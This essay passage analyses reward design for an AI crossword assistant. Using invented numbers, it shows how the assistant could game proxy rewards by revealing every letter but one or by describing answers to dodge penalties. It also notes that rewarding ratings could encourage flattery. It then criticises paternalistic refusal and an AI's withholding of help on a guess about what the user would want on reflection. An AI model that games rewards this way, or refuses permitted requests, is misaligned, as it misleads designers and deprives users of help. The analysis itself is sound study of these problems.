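These studies measure what students can do afterwards, which is the right test for homework but not for the crossword. The woman would not want to spend her evening reading each answer with an explanation, even if that were the fastest way to become a good solver.

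### Scoring the answers she finds

Suppose the designers know that she wants to solve the puzzle, and they reward the assistant for the share of answers the record credits to her. With the invented numbers used earlier, the original shortcut no longer increases its reward. But the record credits her with any answer she completes, so the assistant can still earn the reward by giving her every letter except one.

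| What the assistant does | Reward: answers recorded as hers | What the evening is worth to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives ordinary hints | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fills in the grid | 0 | 0 |
| Gives every letter but one | 1 | 0.1 |

The assistant now gets the most reward by leaving her about 30 letters to type. Her part in the puzzle has become another proxy, which the assistant can increase while doing nearly all of the solving for her.

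The designers could deduct 0.15 for each letter the assistant reveals. If the answers have six letters, revealing five letters of each earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Hints that reveal one letter per answer earn 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so they are the better policy again. But the assistant could avoid the deduction by describing each answer instead, for example as "the capital of France". The user would find every answer, and the reward would return to 1.

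Other measures fail in other ways. If the designers reward the time she spends solving, vague hints will earn more than good ones. Rewarding high ratings from her could encourage flattery. Counting only the letters she types would penalise an assistant that wrote down answers a woman with arthritis had worked out and dictated. A grader who read the whole conversation, as in step-by-step grading, could recognise a hint that gave too much away, but the assistant would then aim for that grader's idea of a fair hint.

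The new reward is still better than rewarding finished grids. The assistant has to keep her involved to earn anything, and even its worst trick leaves her slightly better off than a completed grid would. She would probably also notice that her hints contained five letters out of six, and could complain. Subtler hints are more dangerous because the designers would see a nearly perfect score and she might credit herself with the answers, much as the students misjudged what they had learned.

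### When the user only wants the result

Some people don't value the activity. A man who needs a crossword completed for a prize draw doesn't want hints, and an assistant that makes him work out the answers is obstructing him. Critics can reasonably call this paternalism, or overriding a competent person's choice for their own good.

The charge is strongest when the AI refuses to help. The Turkish tutor was instructed never to give the full solution. That is defensible in a lesson, because the school set the problems to teach the students something, and its aims count even if a student wants only the marks. The same rule would be absurd for an adult stuck on the last clue of a puzzle.

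The assistant has to act before it knows what the user wants, and offering a hint first is much easier to defend than filling in the grid unasked, which makes the decision for the user. If the assistant starts with a hint and gives the answer on request, the man with the prize draw loses a few seconds and the woman can still solve the puzzle herself. Designers could also let users set a preference once, so that he doesn't have to ask for the answer every evening.

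She may even want the assistant to refuse her. At nine o'clock she could tell it not to reveal any answers, however much she asks later. If she then asked at eleven, refusing would follow her own instruction, like the one Alice gave about unhealthy food. But she may have a good reason to change her mind, such as a friend who has arrived and wants to see the solution. The assistant could remind her of what she said and ask her to confirm, which gives her earlier wish some weight but still lets her change her mind.

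Holding back is riskier when an AI does it because it has concluded that a user would thank it on reflection. She can't easily check that guess, and the AI can be wrong about it or use it as an excuse, as Williams and colleagues' model did. An assistant can reasonably use its theory of what is good for her to decide what to offer first, but that theory is a poor reason to refuse her the answer to a crossword clue.
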